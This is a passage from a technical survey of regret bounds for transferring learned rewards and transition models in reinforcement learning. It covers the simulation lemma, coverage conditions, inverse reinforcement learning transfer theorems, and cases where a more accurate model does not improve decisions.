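Neither remedy makes the model more accurate. That requires transitions from the target, which the agent can collect without an expert whenever it is safe to act there. Suppose that forest moves succeed half the time in the target, and that the agent has data from its ten source moves, three of them successful. After twenty moves in the target with ten successes, the pooled estimate is $14/35=0.40$. If the agent discarded the source data, the estimate would be $11/25=0.44$. Source data help at first, but they slow the correction when the dynamics have changed.

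Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Policy-Transition Optimization for Fast Policy Transfer*, update the policy and the source model at the same time as the agent acts in the target. Their update gives more weight to errors that affect value. For each state and action visited in the target, it reduces

$$\sum_{s'}\big(P_T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big)^2\,\big(r+\gamma V(s')\big)^2$$

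where $r$ is the reward for the step and $V$ is the value under the current model. They deliberately change the model slowly, so that the policy can practise in a series of environments between source and target.

In simulations of five walking and swimming robots, with joint lengths and friction changed by up to 20 per cent, the method adapted faster than the alternatives and reached higher final scores. In a simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the model had the right physics and only the pole's length was unknown. Adapting the policy alone was enough when the length changed from 1.0 to 1.2, but failed for larger changes. Updating the model recovered the true length, and adapting both the policy and the model worked fastest for a pole of length 2.0.

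These agents had the true reward. If the reward is learned instead, the weights in the update become partly arbitrary, because $(r+\gamma V(s'))^2$ depends on a constant that demonstrations don't determine. The agent could avoid this by fitting the transitions without the weights, as standard model-based methods do.

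## How model errors become lost value in the target

An agent that plans with a learned reward and a learned transition model relies on both at every step, so small errors can add up to a large loss. Two numbers are enough to put a limit on that loss. Let $e$ be the largest error in the learned reward, and $d$ the largest total error in the learned transition probabilities, over all states and actions in the target:

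$$|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|\le e,\qquad \sum_{s'}\big|P_T(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big|\le d$$

If a forest move succeeds with probability 0.30 and the learned model gives 0.35, the probability of failure is also wrong by 0.05, so the total error is 0.1. If the true and learned rewards all lie between 0 and 1, every policy is worth between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so regret can't exceed that upper limit.

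### One policy under two models

Take any policy $\pi$. Write $V(s)$ for its true value in the target and $\hat V(s)$ for its value according to the learned models. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, the two calculations differ by

$$R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\hat R(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$$

Adding and subtracting $\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T(s'\mid s,a)\hat V(s')$ splits this into two parts:

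$$\underbrace{R-\hat R+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big(P_T-\hat P\big)\hat V(s')}_{\delta^{\pi}(s,a)}\;+\;\gamma\sum_{s'}P_T\,\big(V(s')-\hat V(s')\big)$$

The quantity $\delta^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the error about this one step. What remains is the difference between $V$ and $\hat V$ one step later, in the states that the agent really reaches, and the same split applies there. Repeating it forever gives

$$V^{\pi}_{P_T}(R)-V^{\pi}_{\hat P}(\hat R)=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}_{P_T}(s,a)\,\delta^{\pi}(s,a)$$

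The total error is therefore a sum of one-step errors, each weighted by the policy's occupancy. In a University of Washington lecture, Jamieson proves a version of this identity for a known reward with the models' roles swapped, so that the visits come from the learned model and the values from the real one.

The reward contributes at most $e$ to each one-step error. The errors in an action's transition probabilities sum to zero, so at worst the model shifts a probability of $d/2$ between the best and the worst next state, whose values differ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so

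$$\big|V^{\pi}_{P_T}(R)-V^{\pi}_{\hat P}(\hat R)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(e+\frac{\gamma d}{2(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

Researchers call this result the *simulation lemma*.

### From one policy to regret

Adding and subtracting the values of the optimal policy $\pi^{\star}$ and the transferred policy $\hat\pi$ under the learned models gives

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)=\;&\big[V^{\pi^{\star}}_{P_T}(R)-V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\hat P}(\hat R)\big]+\big[V^{\pi^{\star}}_{\hat P}(\hat R)-V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}(\hat R)\big]\\&+\big[V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}(\hat R)-V^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(R)\big]\end{aligned}$$

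The middle bracket is never positive, because the agent chose $\hat\pi$ as the best policy under the learned models. The other two are one-policy errors: how much the models undervalue the optimal policy, and how much they overvalue the transferred one. Each obeys the simulation lemma, so

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(e+\frac{\gamma d}{2(1-\gamma)}\right)$$

If the planner's policy is not optimal under the learned models, its shortfall in value adds to the bound. The same argument bounds the soft regret of an agent that plans soft-optimally, but the values include the entropy bonus, which widens their range. With five actions and a temperature of 1, the wider range makes the transition part of the bound about 2.6 times as large.

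### Why long horizons are dangerous

Suppose the reward error is 0.05 and the transition error is 0.1. At a discount of 0.9, the bracket in the bound is $0.05+0.45=0.5$, and the bound is $2\times0.5/0.1=10$. Since no policy can lose more than 10, the bound is uninformative. At a discount of 0.5, the bracket is $0.05+0.05=0.1$ and the bound is 0.4, while the largest possible loss is 2.

Dividing the bound by the largest possible loss makes the difference clear:

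$$\frac{\text{bound}}{\text{largest possible loss}}=2e+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,d$$

The reward error has the same weight at every discount, while the weight of the transition error rises from 1 at a discount of 0.5 to 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise notes that the transition term in the simulation lemma grows with the square of the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and that reward errors are less severe.

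Part of the trouble is that the standard bound is loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace this to the way errors accumulate in the usual proof, which lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step. With a transition error of 0.1, the misplaced probability reaches 100 per cent after 20 steps. But probability that the model has already misplaced can't go wrong a second time. By tracking the overlap between the true and predicted distributions, they show that at least $0.95^{20}\approx36$ per cent is still in the right place after 20 steps. Their bound for one policy is

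$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-e}{1-\gamma(1-d/2)}$$

and they construct a pair of environments where the error is exactly this large. Twice this bound limits regret.

Small errors can still cause large losses over a long horizon. Suppose an agent chooses one of two machines and then runs it forever. Machine A earns 1 per step and never breaks. Machine B earns less and breaks with probability 0.05 at each step, after which it earns nothing. The learned models wrongly predict that A earns 0.95 and breaks with probability 0.05 at each step, while B never breaks and earns 0.05 more than it really does. These errors are the same size as those above. If B's true earnings are just high enough to make it look better than A, the agent chooses B and loses the amount in the last column.

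| Discount | Largest possible loss | Standard bound | Twice Lobel and Parr's bound | Loss with the machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 6.9 | 5.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,000 | 168 | 98 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses almost all the value. The example is extreme because every error is in the harmful direction and recurs at every step, whereas random errors in different places partly cancel.

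A guarantee for long tasks therefore needs very accurate transition probabilities. To keep the transition part of the standard bound below a tenth of the largest possible loss, the total error in these probabilities must be at most 0.1 at a discount of 0.5, 0.011 at 0.9 and 0.001 at 0.99. For example, a move in a forest might succeed with probability 0.3 and otherwise leave the agent where it was. To make the average error this small, a learner needs about 50 recorded attempts at the move for a discount of 0.5, 4,300 for 0.9 and 520,000 for 0.99.

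### Errors matter where the policies go

The bound so far treats every state and action as if it had the largest error. Keeping the occupancies gives a sharper version:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi^{\star}}_{P_T}(s,a)\,\delta^{\pi^{\star}}(s,a)-\sum_{s,a}d^{\hat\pi}_{P_T}(s,a)\,\delta^{\hat\pi}(s,a)$$

A one-step error counts only if the optimal policy or the transferred policy visits that state and action in the real target.

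The earlier map offers a route of four forest moves or one of fourteen open moves, without discounting. The agent has the true reward of −1 per attempt, but its model gives forest moves a success probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3. Under the model, each forest cell takes five attempts to cross on average, so the next cell is worth 5 more than the present one. Each attempt in the forest therefore contributes an error of $(0.3-0.2)\times5=0.5$. The optimal policy makes 13.3 attempts there on average, so the model undervalues it by about 6.7. The transferred policy stays on open ground, where the model is right, so the model values that policy correctly.

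The sharper bound is therefore 6.7, compared with an actual regret of 4.2. The difference is the middle bracket that the derivation dropped. Under the model, the forest route is 2.5 attempts worse than the open one. The uniform bound is useless here because, at a discount of 0.99, it would allow almost twenty times the largest possible loss.

If the model were also badly wrong about a swamp, the sharper bound would stay at 6.7 as long as neither route entered the swamp and the model assigned zero probability to slipping into it. But the agent can't calculate this bound, because it doesn't know the optimal policy or the true occupancies. It needs data that cover both policies.

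Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express this need as a ratio. Let $c^{\pi}$ be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between the share of time that policy $\pi$ spends there and that pair's share of the training data. Let $\bar d$ be the model's average total transition error on the training distribution. For an agent that knows the reward and plans exactly, with rewards between 0 and 1,

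$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{c^{\hat\pi}+c^{\pi^{\star}}}{2}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bar d$$

With an average error of 0.01 and a discount of 0.9, the bound is 0.9 if both ratios are 1. If the ratio is 2 for the optimal policy and 50 for the transferred policy, the bound rises to 23.4, more than twice the largest possible loss.

The ratio for the optimal policy is unavoidable because no learner can expect to match a policy that spends its time where there are almost no data. The ratio for the transferred policy arises because the learner fits its model before it knows which states its plan will reach. Data spread evenly over all states and actions would limit both ratios, but only to the number of state-action pairs, which is 2,000 on a map of 400 cells with five actions.

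Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to run the current policy in the real system, add the new transitions to the data, refit the model and repeat. An agent could do this if it can safely practise in the target, but not if it has only source data. In that case, its ratios compare visits in the target with data from a different environment.

### How source errors enter the reward

These bounds take the reward error $e$ as given. Metelli and colleagues ask where it comes from, for an expert who always takes the best action. They describe the whole *feasible set*, the rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal in the source. A reward belongs to it if and only if it has the form

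$$R(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P_S(s'\mid s,a)V(s')-\zeta(s,a)$$

where $P_S$ is the source's transition model, $V$ is any function of the state, and $\zeta$ is zero for the expert's action and zero or more for every other action. The terms in $V$ are potential shaping. The function $\zeta$ sets how much worse each rejected action is.

A learner has to estimate both the source dynamics and the expert's policy. For every reward in the true feasible set, Metelli and colleagues prove that the estimated set contains a reward $\hat R$ with

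$$|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|\le \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{mistaken}}(s,a)+\gamma\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P_S(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P_S(s'\mid s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_{\text{mistaken}}$ is 1 if the learner wrongly infers that the expert takes this action, and 0 otherwise. If the expert is deterministic, one observation in each state removes this part. The other part has the same form as the error that inaccurate counts cause for a soft-optimal expert.

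With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount of 0.9 and a source transition error of 0.1, the second part can reach 0.45, nine times the reward error of 0.05 in the worked example. If an agent also plans with the same transition model in a target with the same dynamics, the error enters the worst-case bound twice, once through the reward and once through the plan. In practice, the two effects can partly cancel.

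The theorem compares two sets, so it guarantees that a good estimate exists but not that an IRL algorithm will select it.

### The assumption about the target

To transfer rewards from the source to the target, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward in the source's feasible set is also feasible in the target. This means that any reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal in the source must also make the expert's behaviour optimal in the target. They consider this assumption unavoidable in their setting, because the demonstrations don't show how bad the rejected actions are. They mention two alternatives, observing the expert in several environments or assuming that the expert is soft-optimal.

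The two forest maps violate the assumption, because a penalty on trees explains the expert's detour on the first map but leads to the wrong route on the second.

The assumption usually fails when the dynamics change, because it requires both environments to allow exactly the same shaping changes. A reward that consists only of potential shaping is feasible in the source, and so is its negative. If both are feasible in the target, the expert's policy there must be both the best and the worst policy under the same reward, so all policies must be equally good. This is possible only if the reward is also pure shaping under the target's dynamics. The largest principal angle between the two environments' sets of shaping changes must therefore be zero.

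### Two lemmas and a sample bound

Since the agent knows the target's dynamics $P_T$ and discount $\gamma_T$, it plans with only one wrong model. The first of Metelli and colleagues' simulation lemmas limits the error in the optimal action values:

$$\big|Q^{\star}_{R}(s,a)-Q^{\star}_{\hat R}(s,a)\big|\le\max_{\pi\in\{\pi^{\star},\hat\pi\}}\sum_{x,u}d^{\pi}_{P_T}(x,u\mid s,a)\,\big|R(x,u)-\hat R(x,u)\big|$$

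Here $d^{\pi}_{P_T}(x,u\mid s,a)$ is the occupancy of state $x$ and action $u$ for an agent that starts by taking action $a$ in state $s$. As in the sharper regret bound, errors count only where one of the two policies goes in the target environment.

Their second lemma turns this error into lost value:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma_T}\,\max_{s,a}\big|Q^{\star}_{R}(s,a)-Q^{\star}_{\hat R}(s,a)\big|$$

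Bounding regret through action values gives a looser worst-case bound than comparing the two policies directly. With a reward error of 0.05 and a discount of 0.9, the action values can be wrong by 0.5, and the lemma's bound on regret is 10. The bound from direct comparison is only $2\times0.05/0.1=1$. Metelli and colleagues also give a sharper, state-by-state version of the second lemma, but it depends on the particular transferred policy.

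The simplest way to collect data is to sample every state and action equally often until the confidence intervals are narrow enough. To estimate the target's action values to within $\varepsilon$, ignoring constants and logarithms, this takes at most

$$n\;\lesssim\;\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|S|\,|A|}{(1-\gamma_T)^2(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, where $\gamma$ is the source's discount and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Raising both discounts from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this number by about 12,000. If the aim is to guarantee the same regret rather than the same accuracy in action values, the second lemma adds another factor of 100.

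Their adaptive method, TRAVEL, saves samples by using what is known about the target to focus on the source states and actions whose rewards matter to policies that might be optimal there. On a chain of six states, it came close to optimal behaviour with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better with very few samples.

### An obstacle in a small grid

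Metelli and colleagues tested transfer on a 3×3 grid with an obstacle in the central cell. An agent that tries to cross the obstacle bounces back with probability 0.8 in the source and 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the four targets.

Suppose the goal is directly across the obstacle from the start, so going around takes four moves. At a bounce probability of 0.8, the direct route takes six moves on average, five to enter the central cell and one to leave it, so the expert goes around. The direct route averages three moves at 0.5, 2.25 at 0.2 and two at 0, so an agent that copies the detour loses more as the obstacle gets easier to cross.

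Across 200 runs, behavioural cloning worked well when the target matched the source and got worse as the two diverged. The learned reward led to an optimal policy in every target. The IRL algorithm had chosen the reward in the feasible set with the widest gap between the expert's action and the alternatives.

The experiment probably violates the assumption about feasible rewards. A penalty for entering the central cell would explain a detour in the source as well as the true reward does, but it would also send the agent around when the obstacle never blocks it. If so, the transfer succeeded because of how the algorithm chose among the feasible rewards, and because the true reward depended only on the state. In a separate test on 200 random problems, three purposeful ways of choosing a reward reduced the error faster than choosing one at random.

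### Two estimated models, one environment

In *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study an agent that plans with an estimated reward and an estimated transition model, like the agent in the derivation above. They evaluate its policy under the true reward and dynamics. But the agent acts in the same environment where it learned, so the dynamics do not change.

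Their learner also can't sample states at will. Each episode starts in the same state and lasts $H$ steps, and the learner has to reach a state before it can see what the expert would do there.

For the reward error, they prove a bound that compares the two policies directly. In the notation used here,

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^{\star}}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\big(R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

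This avoids the extra factor in Metelli and colleagues' second lemma. It also shows that an error in the reward for a place cancels if both policies visit that place equally often. For example, if every good route starts on the same road, a wrong reward for that road does no harm. A companion lemma weights transition errors by occupancy, as the simulation lemma above does.

The AceIRL algorithm keeps a confidence interval for the reward of each state and action. It explores with whichever policy should most reduce the uncertainty about policies that might be optimal. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most about $H^5R_{\max}^2|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, so doubling the episode length $H$ multiplies this bound by 32. A learner that can sample any state at will has the same worst-case bound.

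Learners needed many more samples when they had to move through the environment to reach a state than when they could sample any state directly. In one test, the learner could take any of four paths with different, unknown chances of getting through, and only one led to a reward. Lindner and colleagues counted the samples needed to bring regret below 40 per cent of the gap between the best and worst policies. Uniform sampling with free choice of states needed about 1,900, AceIRL 10,800 and random exploration 17,800. A simpler version of AceIRL, which explored wherever its current uncertainty was greatest, needed 24,200, more than random exploration.

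These results don't carry over to a new target. In the original environment, the agent can reuse data about the states it visited, and a reward fitted with a wrong transition model can compensate for that model's errors.

### Coverage of the target policy

*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao, Wang and Bai, 2024) proves transfer theorems without Metelli and colleagues' assumption about feasible rewards. In the paper's main setting, the learner has a fixed set of source episodes collected by some policy $b$, along with information about the expert's actions in the states visited. The learner estimates the dynamics by counting, then subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever data are scarce. The penalty is large enough that, with high probability, the estimated reward never exceeds the exact one.

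This caution removes half of the regret bound. If the agent plans with the target's true dynamics and $\hat R\le R$ everywhere, it can't overvalue the transferred policy. Only the undervaluing of the optimal policy remains:

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi)\le\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi^{\star}}_{P_T}(s,a)\big(R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

The source data therefore have to cover only one good target policy, not every policy that the planner might choose. Zhao and colleagues measure this coverage with the number

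$$C=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_{P_T}(s,a)}{d^{\,b}_{P_S}(s,a)}$$

which they calculate separately for each time step. The numerator is how often a near-optimal policy $\pi$ visits the pair in the target, and the denominator is how often the data-collecting policy visited it in the source. If $\pi$ makes a certain forest move in half of its episodes, and the source data contain that move in one episode out of a hundred, $C$ is at least 50.

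The number of source episodes in their theorem grows in proportion to $C$, so this agent would need fifty times as many as one whose data matched the target policy perfectly. If the source data never include a move that the target policy makes, for example because the expert avoided the forest, $C$ is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

A second theorem covers a learner that can explore the source environment before transfer. The result then depends on the best coverage that any source policy could achieve, so a move the expert never made is no longer an obstacle if the learner can try it. However, the theorem applies only to extremely small error tolerances. For 25 states, five actions and ten steps, the threshold is about $3\times10^{-22}$.

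Neither theorem determines which reward is the expert's. For each choice of $V$ and $\zeta$ in the feasible set, the method produces an estimated reward, and the theorem compares it with the exact reward for the same choice. Nobody knows which choice gives the expert's reward, so the regret in the theorem is measured under some reward that fits the demonstrations, and the agent could still do badly under the expert's own.

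### What each bound assumes about the target

| Result | What the agent has in the target | Which errors the bound covers | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound derived above | A learned model | Reward and transitions | Known limits $e$ and $d$ on the errors |
| Ross and Bagnell | Data from the target itself | Transitions | Data cover the optimal and the transferred policy |
| Metelli and colleagues | The exact dynamics and discount | Reward | Every reward feasible in the source is feasible in the target |
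| Lindner and colleagues | The source is the target | Reward and transitions | The learner can explore and ask the expert |
| Zhao and colleagues | True dynamics, or practice in the target | Reward | Source data cover a near-optimal target policy |

None of the four published results covers the agent that Herman and colleagues studied, which carries both models to a new place and has no data from it. The regret bound derived above does apply to that agent, but only if something limits the transition error in the target. That error has two sources:

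$$\sum_{s'}|P_T-\hat P|\;\le\;\sum_{s'}|P_S-\hat P|+\sum_{s'}|P_T-P_S|$$

More source data can reduce only the first sum, so the agent has to assume a limit on the second. For a model that describes terrain types, both sums compare the same type of terrain in the two places.

In the earlier example of rain-softened forest, the learner's estimate was 0.27 and the true value in the target was 0.40. If a failed move leaves the agent where it was, the total error is 0.26. Unlimited source data would raise the estimate only to 0.30, leaving an error of 0.20. At a discount of 0.9, that error makes the uniform bound 1.8 times the largest possible loss. The actual regret could still be zero, for instance if the forest route is so much shorter that the agent takes it anyway.

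## When a more accurate model gives better behaviour and when it does not

A bound on lost value limits how bad a transferred policy can be, but the actual regret can lie anywhere below that limit, so it can rise while the bound falls. Herman and colleagues expected more accurate models to produce better policies in environments without new demonstrations. This is often true, but the bounds do not imply it, and a small example shows how the expectation can fail.

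### A wrong pair that chooses correctly

An agent has to get past a forest cell. Each attempt to cross costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, and a failed attempt leaves the agent where it was, so crossing costs $c/p$ on average. The true values are $c=1$ and $p=0.25$, which give an average cost of 4. The agent has learned $c=2$ and $p=0.5$, which also give 4. It knows that a detour costs 6, so it correctly goes through the forest.

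Now suppose someone corrects only the success probability. The estimated cost of crossing becomes $2/0.25=8$, and the agent takes the detour and loses 2.

The one-step errors behind the regret bound explain what happened. The learned reward overstates the cost of each attempt by 1. The learned success probability is 0.25 too high, and a crossing is worth 4 under the learned models, so this error understates the cost by $0.25\times4=1$. The two errors cancel, but the bound has to cover the case where they add up. The agent actually makes four attempts on average, so the bound is $4\times(1+1)=8$. Correcting $p$ removes one error and halves the bound.

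| Cost per attempt | Success probability | Estimated forest cost | Route | Bound on regret | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (learned) | 0.5 (learned) | 4 | Forest | 8 | 0 |
| 2 (learned) | 0.25 (true) | 8 | Detour | 4 | 2 |
| 1 (true) | 0.5 (learned) | 2 | Forest | 2 | 0 |
| 1 (true) | 0.25 (true) | 4 | Forest | 0 | 0 |

Correcting only the cost does no harm here, but it would if the detour cost 3. The agent would then estimate the forest at 2, go in and lose 1, whereas with the learned pair it would have taken the detour.

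### Why the errors tend to offset

IRL makes this kind of cancellation likely because errors in the transition model can lead to compensating errors in the inferred reward. In the earlier forest examples, a learner whose model makes the forest too easy to cross infers too large a penalty per attempt. When a reward fits a soft-optimal expert perfectly under a wrong transition model, planning with that reward and model reproduces the expert's policy in the source environment. Replacing only the transition model cannot improve on that policy there, and usually produces a worse one.

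The logarithm of the estimated crossing cost is $\log\hat c-\log\hat p$. If the errors in the two logarithms are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in the difference has standard deviation of about $1.4\sigma$. Correcting either estimate reduces this to $\sigma$, so on average the agent chooses better. If the errors are identical because one estimate was fitted to the other, they cancel, and correcting only one estimate raises the error in the difference from zero to $\sigma$. Improving the transition model is therefore safer when the reward came from separate evidence.

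A learner that gets a more accurate model of the source dynamics should also run IRL again. The expert's behaviour implies $c/p=4$, so with $p=0.25$ the new reward has $c=1$. Rerunning IRL requires no new demonstrations, but the learner must have kept the old ones.

The cancellation holds in any target where the decisions depend only on $c/p$, however long the detours are. It fails where the target combines the learned cost with a different success probability. Suppose the target has a cleared forest path on which every move succeeds. A cell of this path costs 1, but the learned reward puts the cost at 2. If the alternative costs 1.5, the agent takes it and loses 0.5.

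### When demonstrations can separate the pairs

If an expert crosses the forest when the detour costs 5 but not when it costs 3, then $c/p$ lies between 3 and 5. More choices of this kind can narrow the range around 4, but they can't distinguish a cost of 1 with a probability of 0.25 from a cost of 2 with a probability of 0.5, because both give $c/p = 4$.

Recorded attempts can identify the success probability, because their outcomes depend on it and not on the cost. If the true probability is 0.25, then 35 recorded attempts, which yield about nine crossings, typically favour 0.25 over 0.5 by about a hundred to one. Once the probability is known, the actions determine the cost.

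If the expert never enters the uncleared part of the forest, the learner can still tell the pairs apart by whether the expert takes the cleared path. When the alternative to the path costs 1.5, an expert with $c=1$ takes the path and an expert with $c=2$ does not. This works only if an attempt costs the same on the path as in the rest of the forest, which the learner has to assume.

How often an expert makes a risky choice can also help distinguish the true pair from the learned one. Suppose the expert may make a single attempt at a prize worth 8. The attempt is worth $0.25\times8-1=1$ under the true pair and $0.5\times8-2=2$ under the learned one. A soft-optimal expert with a temperature of 1 would try 73 per cent of the time under the true pair and 88 per cent under the learned one. A perfectly optimal expert would always try under either pair, so its choices would not help distinguish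 them.

All this assumes that the expert knows the real success probability. If not, even an accurate transition model can lead to a wrong reward, as with the expert who wrongly feared the forest.

### Errors that change no decision

With the true cost of 1 per attempt and a detour of 6, the agent takes the forest whenever its estimate of $p$ exceeds 1/6. Improving the estimate from 0.9 to 0.25 removes a large error but doesn't change the agent's route, and neither does improving it from 0.05 to 0.15, because the agent still goes around. Improving it from 0.16 to 0.17 makes the agent switch to the forest, which removes the whole regret of 2. On a single map, regret stays flat over wide ranges of accuracy and jumps between them. Averaging over many targets with different detours smooths out the jumps.

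More generally, if the models' estimate of every policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the agent will choose a policy whose true value is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. If every other deterministic policy is worse than the best by more than $2\varepsilon$, regret is already zero and a more accurate model can't reduce it. Errors about states that neither the optimal nor the transferred policy visits are also harmless.

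A large error on the agent's path can also be harmless if it affects all the available actions equally. For example, overestimating the value of every action in a state by 10 does not change which action ranks highest.

### Solving for the reward and the target's values together

The sepsis experiment by Hao and colleagues shows how much value error can disappear with almost no effect on behaviour. Their agent has expert records from the source and transitions from the target, without rewards. To settle which of the many fitting rewards to use, they fix the reward of one action, no treatment, at a given number $g(s)$ in each state. Writing $a_0$ for no treatment, the formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward then becomes an equation for the source's state values:

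$$V(s)=g(s)-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_S(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

These values determine the rewards of all the other treatments.

The two-stage method solves the source equations approximately, freezes the resulting reward and then solves for the target's action values. To first order, its error in the target comes from errors in the estimated source and target transitions and from the *source residual*, the amount by which the first stage's solution fails to satisfy the source equations.

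The joint method solves the source and target equations as one problem, which removes the first-order effect of the source residual. Suppose the estimated value of a state is too high by 1, and a patient who gets no treatment stays in that state. At the source's discount of 0.95, the two sides of the source equation differ by only 0.05 for that choice. Dividing this difference by $1-0.95$ recovers the full error of 1. Solving the equations together in effect subtracts that error from the target equation. The errors in the estimated transitions remain. Hao and colleagues caution that joint estimation may not perform better on every data set, because it fits a larger problem at once.

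Their simulator has 128 patient states and 8 actions, the possible combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). For the target environment, they shifted on average 1.5 per cent of the probability for each state and action, and raised the discount to 0.975. The table shows averages over 100 runs at the lowest temperature, with the smallest source sample. The last column shows results for a variant that starts from the two-stage solution and learns a joint correction to it.

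| Measure | Two-stage | Joint | Joint correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error in target state values, all states weighted equally | 83.38 | 6.739 | 6.415 |
| Squared error in target action values, weighted by the data | 5.413 | 3.173 | 3.262 |
| Squared error in the reward | 5.632 | 4.756 | 18.62 |
| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 | 0.168 |

The drop in regret is small but probably real, since regret varied by only about 0.001 between runs.

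Hao and colleagues split the error in state values into two parts. One comes from misjudging how much the chosen actions are worth, and the other from choosing actions with different probabilities than the optimal policy does. The first part was 82.74 for the two-stage method and 6.72 for the joint method, and the second was 0.016 for both. The two-stage agent was therefore already choosing almost the same treatments as the optimal policy, and the joint method mainly improved the forecast of their results. A hospital might want that forecast for other reasons, but switching to the joint method would barely change how it treats patients.

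The variant's reward error was more than three times that of the two-stage method, yet its regret was slightly lower. The estimator calculates each treatment's reward relative to no treatment, so an error about no treatment spreads to all the others. The variant's squared error for no treatment was 489.2, compared with 121.8 for the joint method. Both had the same small error when weighted by the source data, so the large errors must be where the data are sparse. The agent's choices in the target evidently did not depend much on those errors.

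When Hao and colleagues removed a penalty that keeps the source solution from drifting, the reward became much less accurate, but target values and regret stayed competitive. The joint method had fitted the reward for use in one target environment. Transferring such a reward to a third environment would be risky, because nothing there would necessarily offset its errors.

The ranking of the methods stayed the same when the researchers made the shift in dynamics about six times larger. But they scored every policy with the reward that their no-treatment rule selects, so the experiment does not test whether the rule selects the right reward. An agent with no data from the target environment could not use the joint method.

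### Better predictions without better control

Researchers have studied the same gap in transition models trained for known rewards. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the likelihood a model assigns to the next step is not always correlated with how well an agent performs when it plans with the model. They called this problem *objective mismatch*, because training maximises one quantity in the hope of improving another. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) explains that a policy may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of an inaccurate one.

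In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) measured which prediction errors matter for planning. They used models that predict a compressed description of the future and compared the predictions for 300 action sequences from the same start. They split the error into a part shared by all the sequences and a part that affects the differences between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of four kinds of model and four simulated tasks.

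Min and colleagues next replaced one part of the predictions at a time with its true value. In six of the 16 combinations, correcting only the differences ranked the action sequences better than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. The opposite was not clearly true in any combination. In a separate study with a fifth model, however, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. Correcting the shared part can improve the ranking because the planner scores a sequence by the distance between its predicted end point and the goal. If the goal is at 0 and two sequences end at −1 and 2, the first is closer, but if the model shifts both predictions by −1, to −2 and 1, the second appears closer.

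These corrections used knowledge of the true outcomes, which no real agent has. Attempts to achieve the same effect through training had unclear results. One training objective reduced the error in differences on a robot-arm task by 8.4 per cent, while the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points (interval −8.1 to 3.5). Removing the part of the training that keeps the compressed descriptions distinct reduced prediction error by a factor of about 10,000, but success fell on every task. The model had learned descriptions that were easy to predict because they hardly distinguished one situation from another.

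The distance to the goal can also affect whether a more accurate model plans better. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of a model whose one-step errors differed by a factor of seven on a simple two-room navigation task. The more accurate versions did better when the goal was nearby, but when it was distant, the least accurate version planned best by a wide margin and the other two finished farther from the goal than an agent that moved at random. Each version came from a single training run on one task, so the reversal may not be typical. Tests with video-generating models gave a similar result. *World-in-World* (2025) found that realistic images did not guarantee success, and that it mattered more whether the predictions responded correctly to the agent's actions.

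*Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) points out that current benchmarks do not compare a robot that plans with predictions against a matched robot that acts directly. They therefore can't show how much prediction contributes.

Most of this work keeps the agent in the environment where its model was trained. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), objective mismatch is often acceptable there, because the model needs to be accurate only along the agent's usual path. When the environment changes, so does the path, and dealing with the mismatch becomes critical.

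### Training a model for its decisions

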